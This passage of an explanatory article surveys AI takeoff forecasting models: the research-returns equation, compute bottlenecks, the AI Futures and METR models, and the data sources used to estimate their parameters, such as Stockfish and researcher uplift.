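# Gathering data for AI takeoff models on research skill, compute, staff and inference efficiency

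## What takeoff models calculate and what they need to know

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to being far more capable than people. A takeoff model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about research inputs into a forecast of how fast AI improves during that period. These inputs include the number of researchers, the computing power they have for experiments, and how quickly good ideas run out. With different values for these inputs, the same model can produce a takeoff that lasts a few months or one that stalls until somebody adds more chips. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is therefore about quantities that people could measure but mostly haven't measured well.

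AI improves because developers use more computing power ("compute") and find better software. "Software" here means everything except the hardware: algorithms, network designs, training data, training methods, and the tools that turn a model into a working agent. Takeoff models concentrate on software progress because it doesn't require building new factories. If AI can do the research itself, software could in principle improve very quickly on existing chips. Forecasters call accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware a software intelligence explosion.

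### The feedback loop

Researchers propose ideas, write code and test the ideas in experiments, which use compute. The ideas that work become software progress. Better software makes the next AI system more capable and lets the same chips run more copies of it. The copies take over research work, and the cycle repeats with a larger workforce. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that more capable AIs do research faster, and that this research makes them more capable still.

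The increase in labour could be very large, because training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A developer that switches its training chips to running the finished model can run many copies at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that there would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and expects many millions within a few years. But the amount of work they do also depends on how much computation they need. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Takeoff models therefore need data on inference efficiency, which is how much work of a fixed quality an AI system does per unit of compute.

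In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write the workforce as L = H + A·K/c. H is human labour, A is the quality of the software, K here is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the start. Better software raises A, so the same chips can run more AI researchers.

### The research equation and r

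Most takeoff models contain some version of this equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which software quality rises. F combines experiment compute K and research labour L into a single quantity, research input, and θ is a constant. (Whitfill and Wu write φ for the exponent 1−β.)

β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Divide both sides by A and the proportional growth rate comes out as θ · A^(−β) · F^λ. With β = 1, every doubling of software quality halves the percentage gain that the same research effort brings in a month. λ is at most 1 and works as a penalty for doing research in parallel, since people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. With λ = 0.5, a developer needs four times the research input to double the pace.

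The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If research input doubles at a steady rate, software can grow steadily only if the rise in F^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). This happens when software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research input.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and we ignore experiment compute for now, labour is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

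In a toy example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers.

- Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers take 3 months to write six papers, and then four researchers take 4.5 months to write eighteen. Progress fizzles out. The r in this case is about 0.63.
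- Suppose each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers. Two researchers write three papers in 1.5 months, the next doubling takes a little over a month, and each one after that takes 75% as long as the last. The r is about 1.7, and on paper the series reaches infinity after eight months.
- If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers, every doubling takes two months and r is 1.

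Software progress can be fast even when each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought works through a case where the first software doubling after full automation takes one month. With r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in under a year. With r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole infinite series would finish within three months if physical limits didn't stop it first. These figures ignore the penalty for parallel work, which λ represents. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 3, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and λ affects how sharply. Estimates of r from past research fall on both sides of 1.

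### Labour, compute and the bottleneck

That calculation left out the compute used for experiments, which much of the disagreement is about. A million AI researchers might not discover much if they had no chips to test their ideas on.

Economists usually combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function. Arrow and colleagues introduced it in 1961 for capital and labour, as *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016), a critique of climate-economy models, recounts. In AI research it takes this form:

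F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute. σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ), in which more labour always helps but helps less and less. As σ approaches 0 it becomes a strict bottleneck (economists say Leontief), where the scarcer input sets the limit. Here is what happens to research input when labour rises and compute stays put, starting from equal amounts with equal weights:

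| σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (strict bottleneck) | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 30 times |

Apart from the strict bottleneck, the rows barely differ when labour doubles, but they differ enormously when it rises a hundredfold, as it easily could in a takeoff. This makes σ hard to estimate from past data, because modest changes in the mix of staff and chips provide little evidence about extreme ones.

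Whitfill and Wu derive how σ affects the feedback loop when compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, and an r greater than 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the input compounds, so the condition becomes (1−γ)·r > 1, and with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research input has an upper limit no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

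These conditions are about unlimited growth, but forecasters mostly care about the next few years. If σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling on research input is very high. At σ = 0.87 with equal weights, unlimited labour raises research input about a hundredfold before the curve flattens. That leaves room for quite a dramatic takeoff, even though compute is a bottleneck in the strict sense.

Researchers also disagree about what K should measure. It could be raw compute, or the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the scale of its best models, which Whitfill and Wu calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. More efficient software increases the effective amount of both equally, so the ratio doesn't improve. Forethought is more optimistic because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Both can be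 true, since an experiment of a given quality comes to need less compute while an experiment at the frontier does not. The effect on takeoff depends on how much researchers can learn from the smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ changes from substitutes to complements depending on which measure of K they use.

The models also assume a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, but *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* argues that substitution tends to get easier as a new technology spreads. Lifland expects something similar in AI, where projects with vast amounts of labour could move into research that needs fewer experiments.

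### Effective compute and capability indexes

The models also need a single measure of how capable the AI is. The usual choice is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software. If software gets five times more efficient, a developer can reach the same performance with a fifth of the training compute. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026), compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold.

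Judging whether systems have "the same performance" requires a common measure, as the AI Futures Project points out. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points, and in August 2026 it set this relationship using a current score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. It also concedes that treating capability as determined by training compute alone looks "increasingly fraught". An error in the index would directly affect the estimate of software progress, and therefore r.

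### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model is the most elaborate in regular use, with 33 parameters by Kwa's count. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) divides the path into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a developer's coding. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters extended the trend in time horizons and guessed which horizon would amount to full coding automation. They then adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

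Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive. One uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The method they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. In the simple version, Daniel Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and sets the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

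All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasters took some comfort from this. I'd discount it somewhat

The same people chose the inputs for all three by judgement, and they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Their own median forecasts for an Automated Coder also differ, with Kokotajlo giving November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

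The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly its taste improves after that.

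In the third stage AI does all the research, and the milestones cover general ability, up to an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Extra coding labour helps less and less because experiment compute runs short. Better taste still helps because it raises the value of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from taste alone, as AI with better taste improves the software and the better software yields AI with better taste. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of software quality, this loop accelerates when m is greater than β in the research equation.

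In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant, assume cognitive labour is proportional to the level of software, and rely mainly on trends in how much compute AI needs to reach a given performance. The AI Futures forecasters think AI research taste is more useful to track, but it has almost no historical record, while efficiency trends have a long one.

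With Lifland's settings, the December model gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60% based on judgement, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. In the August version, software discoveries now have to go through a training run before the AI benefits from them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

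New measurements have moved the forecasts a lot. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been under 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a match with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. All the forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately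 slows down.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the model treats the step from superhuman AI research to general superintelligence as just more AI research. People who expect slower progress often think this step depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in fields other than AI, and METR's measurement provides no evidence about that. The objection is fair, since the AI Futures forecasters themselves call their translation from research skill to general ability very rough.

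### METR's simpler model and two older ones

Kwa built a model with eight parameters to find out how much of the detail matters. It comes down to two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = logistic(v · [log(C·S) − log E])

S is software efficiency (the A of the earlier equation), C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Once AI can do a task, people stop spending time on it and move to the tasks that remain. At f = 0.5 each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at f = 0.99 it gets a hundred times as much. In the second equation, f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, reaching one half when effective compute equals E, and v sets how steep the curve is. Under Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for f to rise from 50% to 73%.

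METR's version leaves out time horizon because the AI Futures Model's dates shift by decades depending on one assumption about how the horizon grows. It doesn't model research taste separately, and automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. It combines labour and compute using Cobb-Douglas, whereas the AI Futures Model treats them as slight complements. Lifland avoided Cobb-Douglas because infinite compute would then give infinite progress. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. The CES formula mostly supports Kwa: at σ = 0.87 and equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies research input by about 6.8, compared with 10 under Cobb-Douglas.

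Kwa's assumptions also rule out a software intelligence explosion. At high levels of automation, labour per remaining task grows as effective compute to the power v, so software progress would keep accelerating on its own only if α·v exceeded β. In Kwa's ranges, α·v is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Even so, the median run passes 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and in most runs software efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. Much of this progress comes from growing supplies of compute and human labour. Kwa presents this as a forecast of when automation arrives, and warns that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

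Two older models started from the compute that full automation might require, which they estimated by comparison with the human brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run, splits software and hardware research into many tasks and calculates how quickly effective compute grows from the level needed for 20% automation to the level needed for 100%. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level general AI in 2040. Newer data on compute and algorithms move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

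Epoch AI's GATE estimates the compute requirement in the same way and also models the automation of AI research. It adds a model of the wider economy, whose growth feeds back into AI progress. With its median settings, GATE reaches human-level general AI in 2034.

Kwa wanted to check the simple model against historical data, but there is little to use because AI automated so little research before 2025. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the inputs. Kwa describes the METR parameters as "basically educated guesses", and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* bases only some of its values on data.

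| Quantity | What it determines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability today (index, time horizon) | Starting point | Measured |
| Total compute and research staff | Research input | Partly measured, from outside estimates |
| Share of compute that goes to experiments | Research input | Mostly a guess |
| Growth of software efficiency | Current pace of progress | Measured, with wide error |
| Returns to research, r | Whether the loop accelerates | Rough estimates from past records |
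| Elasticity of substitution, σ | How hard compute limits progress | Estimates conflict |
| Inference efficiency | Number of AI researchers per chip | Partly measured, through prices |
| Coding uplift today | Date of full coding automation | Partly measured; sources disagree |
| Capability needed for full coding automation | Date of full coding automation | Guess |
| Speed at which tasks become automatable, v | Pace of automation | Guess |
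| Growth of AI research taste, m | Speed of takeoff after coding | Mostly a guess |

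## Which unknown quantities change the forecasts most

Takeoff models can help people decide what to measure, even if nobody trusts their forecasts much. A forecaster changes one parameter across its credible range, leaves the others unchanged, and records how far the forecast moves. The forecaster then estimates how much of that range a realistic study could rule out. A parameter that moves the forecast by three years may be a better target than one that moves it by twenty, if a few months of work would halve the uncertainty in the first and no study could narrow the second.

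The ranking of parameters is only as reliable as the ranges of values tested for them, which forecasters mostly set by judgement. A range that is too narrow makes a parameter look unimportant. Changing one parameter at a time also misses effects that appear only when two change together.

### The date of automation

Kwa tested METR's eight-parameter model in this way. The simulation drew the other parameters at random from their ranges, and Kwa recorded the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. The parameters β (how fast ideas get harder to find) and v (how quickly tasks become automatable) had most of the influence on that year.

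Neither β nor the growth in effective compute needed to raise automation from 50% to 73% moves the date very far alone. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the date from 2032 to 2034. The date reaches 2036 only if the required growth in effective compute is more than 37-fold. Kwa gets a date after 2036 only when both parameters are unfavourable.

Labour's share of research input has little effect on the forecast date of automation, which is surprising given how much people argue about compute bottlenecks. Automation multiplies labour while compute also grows quickly, so progress is fast whichever input counts for more. The share would matter more in a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, where only labour grows. The ranking of unknown quantities therefore depends on whether the forecaster wants to know when automation arrives or what happens afterwards.

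Changing one assumption about time horizons can move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The assumption, which Kwa left out of the METR model, is how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this. In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI can complete a three-year project with the feedback a human employee gets from a manager, or that it can do so with less feedback.

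Kwa proposes measuring automation more directly. In the METR model, researcher uplift equals 1/(1−f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, so the assumed range of 25% to 50% for January 2026 implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Researchers could estimate f from records of people using coding agents, from randomised trials or by asking staff. To estimate v, they could repeat the uplift studies over time, give older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, or count how many tasks become automated each year. Kokotajlo also wanted a good uplift study every six months, and thought this would give a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons.

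### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought starts once AI can do all AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Compute stays constant. Three quantities drive most of the results, and the gain from parallel labour has a smaller effect:

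| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limits has a uniform distribution. The other quantities have log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. The r in this model already includes labour's share of research input, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

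Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before, and r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limits of software.

With the median values, the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first, so progress accelerates only slightly. After a sixth of the distance to the limits, or just under two orders of magnitude, r drops to 1 and progress then slows. If r started at 2.4, progress would accelerate for 58% of the distance.

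They then ran the simulation many times with random draws from these distributions. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. (The paper rounds these to 60% and 20%.) Within four months, the figures were 41% and 12%. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

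In these runs, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. An initial speed-up above 3 will often be enough for three years of progress in one year, provided r isn't so low that progress slows down first. Ten years of progress in one year also requires that the limits be more than ten orders of magnitude away and that r stay favourable until software gets close to them.

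The estimate of r is worth following step by step:

- Epoch AI's records for computer vision suggest that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers.
- Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, and lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows.
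- Researchers have also benefited from ever larger hardware, on which new kinds of algorithm start to work. To remove this effect, they multiply by 9/16, the ratio between two measured doubling times, and get 1.7.
- They subtract 0.5 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030, which leaves 1.2.

Adjustments based mostly on judgement raise r from 1.4 to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. Without the hardware adjustment, the same method would give about 2.1. A study that settled one of these adjustments could therefore be as useful as another historical estimate of the starting figure.

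The initial speed-up also depends heavily on judgement. Answers from five AI researchers implied a 10-fold or 28-fold speed-up, depending on the question. Interviews about working with less compute implied 21-fold, and a simple economic formula gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all of these, because they expect earlier AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements.

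The distance to the limits is the weakest input. One estimate is that the first fully automated researchers will need 100 to a million times as much training computation as a human uses in a lifetime of learning. Improvements on human learning, such as better data, freedom from the brain's physical constraints and better learning algorithms, could add an estimated four to ten orders of magnitude to that distance.

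The paper puts the gain from fundamentally better learning algorithms at 3-fold to 30-fold. One reader saw no reason why it couldn't be 300-fold or three million-fold, and objected that the mathematics made such guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that the simulation is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He agreed that this estimate was especially ungrounded and that a wider range would be fair. But he defended the simulation because people can enter their own assumptions and see what they imply.

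I think the objection is right about the headline percentages, which aren't measured probabilities. But the simulation is still useful for ranking the unknowns by how much they change the forecasts. When Davidson raised the upper end of the gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, from about 15%. So the least well-known input matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes. Davidson thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate of it.

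Davidson and Houlden fix the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, so the simulation can't be used to measure how much σ affects the forecasts. With equal weights on labour and compute, a 900-fold rise in labour multiplies research input by 30 if σ is 1, by 13 if it is 0.87, and by only 2 if it is 0.5. The wide range for the initial speed-up covers some of this uncertainty, but every later doubling still assumes that σ is 1.

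### Acceleration through taste alone

Most of the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model result from research taste alone. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, which presents an early version of the idea, describes how an AI with enough taste might hardly need new experiments because it could infer what to build from old ones.

Progress accelerates when m > β because each doubling of taste then takes less time than the last. Taste doubles once software has doubled 1/m times. By then, better taste has made research twice as productive, but ideas have also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^(β/m). Each doubling of taste therefore takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

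*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. At these values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't cause an explosion. If m were 27% higher, the doublings would take equal time, and above that they would accelerate. If m were twice as high, each doubling would take 22% less time than the last. The uncertainty about m easily covers all these cases, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

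The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of research taste, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. In the median forecast, AI gains about 0.41 of these standard deviations per doubling of effective compute. Acceleration begins at about 0.52, so a measurement would need to be precise enough to distinguish the two values. A rough test probably couldn't do that, though it could distinguish 0.2 from 1.

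The result also depends on how much better the top researchers are. If they got 5.3 times as much value from each experiment instead of 3.7, the same gain in standard deviations would reach the threshold. Researchers could learn something about takeoff by comparing human experts with each other, before testing any AI.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed substantially since AI 2027, its earlier scenario, and the group attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AIs' research taste improves. It based the new estimate on how fast AIs had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. In the model behind AI 2027, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17% of the newer simulations have doublings that shorten that quickly. The share is 35% among simulations in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027,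 so evidence of early coding automation should also raise the estimated chance of a fast takeoff.

In comments on the model, Kwa also lists the rate of taste improvement as the parameter that most affects the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Another influential parameter is the speed of research with unlimited coding labour, for which the forecasters' 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. Kwa thought experiments on taste were already possible and badly needed.

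Even a good measurement of research taste within the human range wouldn't show whether its value keeps growing exponentially with each standard deviation beyond that range, as the model assumes. Kwa points out that, under this assumption, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and doesn't know whether that is realistic. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values, and didn't expect much evidence within a year.

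### From researcher uplift to overall speed

Much of the newer evidence is about researcher uplift, so the models need a way to convert it into a speed-up of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast researchers work. If experiment compute stays the same, four times the labour makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast, and about 3.5 times the labour doubles its speed. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so four times the labour makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires software to advance 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures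 Model would require about 8 times the labour.

Anthropic suggested that doubling overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt strongly doubts this, because a 40-fold uplift in the same formula makes overall progress more than five times as fast.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled to estimate that software must be advancing two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the exponent on labour is 0.5, so the labour required is the square of that speedup, or four to nine times as much.

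Cotra then adds a step that Greenblatt deliberately leaves out. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required uplift may be around 10 after several months, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, but she calls the figure very uncertain.

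The difference between 5.3 and 10 therefore comes partly from the exponents and partly from whether the calculation includes the easy ideas already used up. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. They make a large difference when experiment compute stays the same:

| Exponent on labour | Software speed-up at 10 times the labour | Overall speed-up at 10 times the labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
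|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 times |

A more precise uplift figure would help much less than a more precise exponent. At an exponent of 0.55, uplifts of 8 and 12 give software speed-ups of 3.1 and 3.9, while uncertainty about the exponent gives speed-ups from 2 to 5. The uplift would have to range from 5 to 20 to cause about as much uncertainty.

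At low levels of uplift, uncertainty about the uplift matters more than uncertainty about the exponent. Greenblatt's estimate of uplift at Anthropic at the time was about 1.55, which gives a software speed-up of 1.14 with an exponent of 0.3 and 1.36 with an exponent of 0.7. The disagreement over whether uplift was 1.55 or 4 made a larger difference, because with Greenblatt's preferred exponent the speed-up would be 1.27 or 2.14. The exponent becomes more important as AI does more of the work.

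Uplift is also evidence of how close AI is to automating research. Greenblatt wrote that a confirmed uplift of 4 would shorten the median forecast for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than expected, rather than from the extra speed. I'd therefore still measure uplift carefully, but mainly to forecast when automation will happen.

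Measuring uplift and overall speed-up at the same company would also help estimate the exponent. Suppose overall progress is twice as fast as normal and software normally accounts for two-thirds of it, as Greenblatt assumes. An uplift of 4 would then imply an exponent of 0.66, and an uplift of 12, which Cotra says Anthropic staff informally report, would imply 0.37. These figures are too low if researchers have used up many of the easy ideas, so several measurements over time would be better than one.

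### Observations that would change a forecast

Some useful evidence doesn't correspond neatly to a parameter. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a forum post from January 2026, lists observations that would make its author expect software alone to produce a rapid takeoff, and grades most of them by strength:

| Observation | Question it helps to answer | Strength |
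|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Returns to labour | Strong |
| A trial or natural experiment finds compounding gains from labour | Returns to labour | Strong |
| Developers with less compute keep up through talent | Returns to labour | Medium |
| Automated coders bring large uplift | Returns to labour | Weak |
| Academics and Chinese developers with few chips keep making large contributions | Need for compute | Strong |
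| Methods from small experiments work at large scale | Need for compute | Strong |
| Mathematical or conceptual work proves especially useful | Need for compute | Weak |
| Algorithmic progress barely slows over the next few years | How fast ideas run out | Fairly weak |

The author gives coding uplift little weight because research taste will probably be the main constraint once AI does all the research. A developer could have excellent automated coders and still see progress slow down because its AI chooses poor experiments. Greenblatt and Kwa give uplift much more weight, but largely as evidence of how near automation is.

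Faster progress at a leading developer would be the most immediate evidence of high returns to labour, but experiment compute usually grows at the same time, so the post gives a lot of weight to acceleration after chip supply has tightened. A single increase in pace wouldn't be enough, because more labour makes research faster even when r is below 1; the pace has to keep rising as AI improves.

Evidence on whether AI research will run out of ideas is weaker, because today's progress is a poor guide to how hard it will be to make discoveries nobody has yet attempted. The author would track the time between major new architectures, new parts of training that developers can optimise, and signs from neuroscience that much more efficient learning algorithms exist.

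A commenter objected that data on human researchers might be almost irrelevant. Perhaps superintelligence depends on an ability that AI can increase but humanity barely can, such as learning from far fewer experiments or quickly developing centuries' worth of theory. If so, human research records wouldn't show how much progress that ability could bring.

The author replied that early AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them, so a takeoff is less likely to start if returns to human research are too low to compound. The commenter answered that a later AI might still start one, because each failure rules out only the level of ability reached so far. Both could be right about different stages. Human records are most informative about the start of takeoff, and researchers would have to repeat their measurements with each new generation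 of AI to learn about later stages.

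## Historical records of research inputs and software progress

AI developers have been hiring researchers, buying chips and improving their software for more than a decade. Anyone with good records of all three could work out how much progress the extra inputs produced, and so estimate r and σ without running experiments. Outside researchers don't have such records, so they have used paper counts, job adverts, leaked budgets and guesses about how many chips a company rents.

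Estimating r takes only two growth rates. Over a period of steady software progress:

r = g_A / g_F

Here g_A and g_F are the continuous growth rates of software efficiency and research input (a rate of 1.1 a year means tripling every year). If efficiency triples while research input doubles, efficiency has doubled 1.58 times for one doubling of input, so r is 1.58.

### Chess engines and paper counts

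The best early data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 1.12.

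Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median r was above 1 in all four fields, but no estimate ruled out a value below 1. For each field, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress, which it compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. It gave more weight to the chess result because a single growth rate can't show whether the equation fits.

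Another advantage of the Stockfish data is that they measure efficiency by the computing time needed to play at a given strength, which is close to what determines how many AI researchers can run on a chip. The computer vision data measure training compute, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. But a chess engine isn't much like a language model, so it's hard to say which of these is the best guide to AI research.

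In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill updated the paper-count method for Epoch AI and added language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The language-model estimate was the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals ran from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

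Steady growth rates provide evidence about the ratio λ/β but very little about λ and β separately. Ho and Whitfill's central values, averaged over the three fields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope the ratio is still usable.

However, the separate values affect how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues use them to calculate the acceleration after full automation, assuming no other obstacles. The first software doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two years. With a λ of 0.5, it takes about three years and eight months and requires software to improve more than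 ten-million-fold. r is unlikely to stay constant over such a range.

To separate λ from β, researchers need a record in which research input sometimes grows quickly and sometimes slowly, so they can see how soon the pace of progress responds. Such a record exists for Stockfish but not for language models.

### OpenAI's staff and computing budget

Papers are an odd measure of research at companies that publish less and less of it. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate for language models, using OpenAI's growth since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They treated research input as a weighted average of two things:

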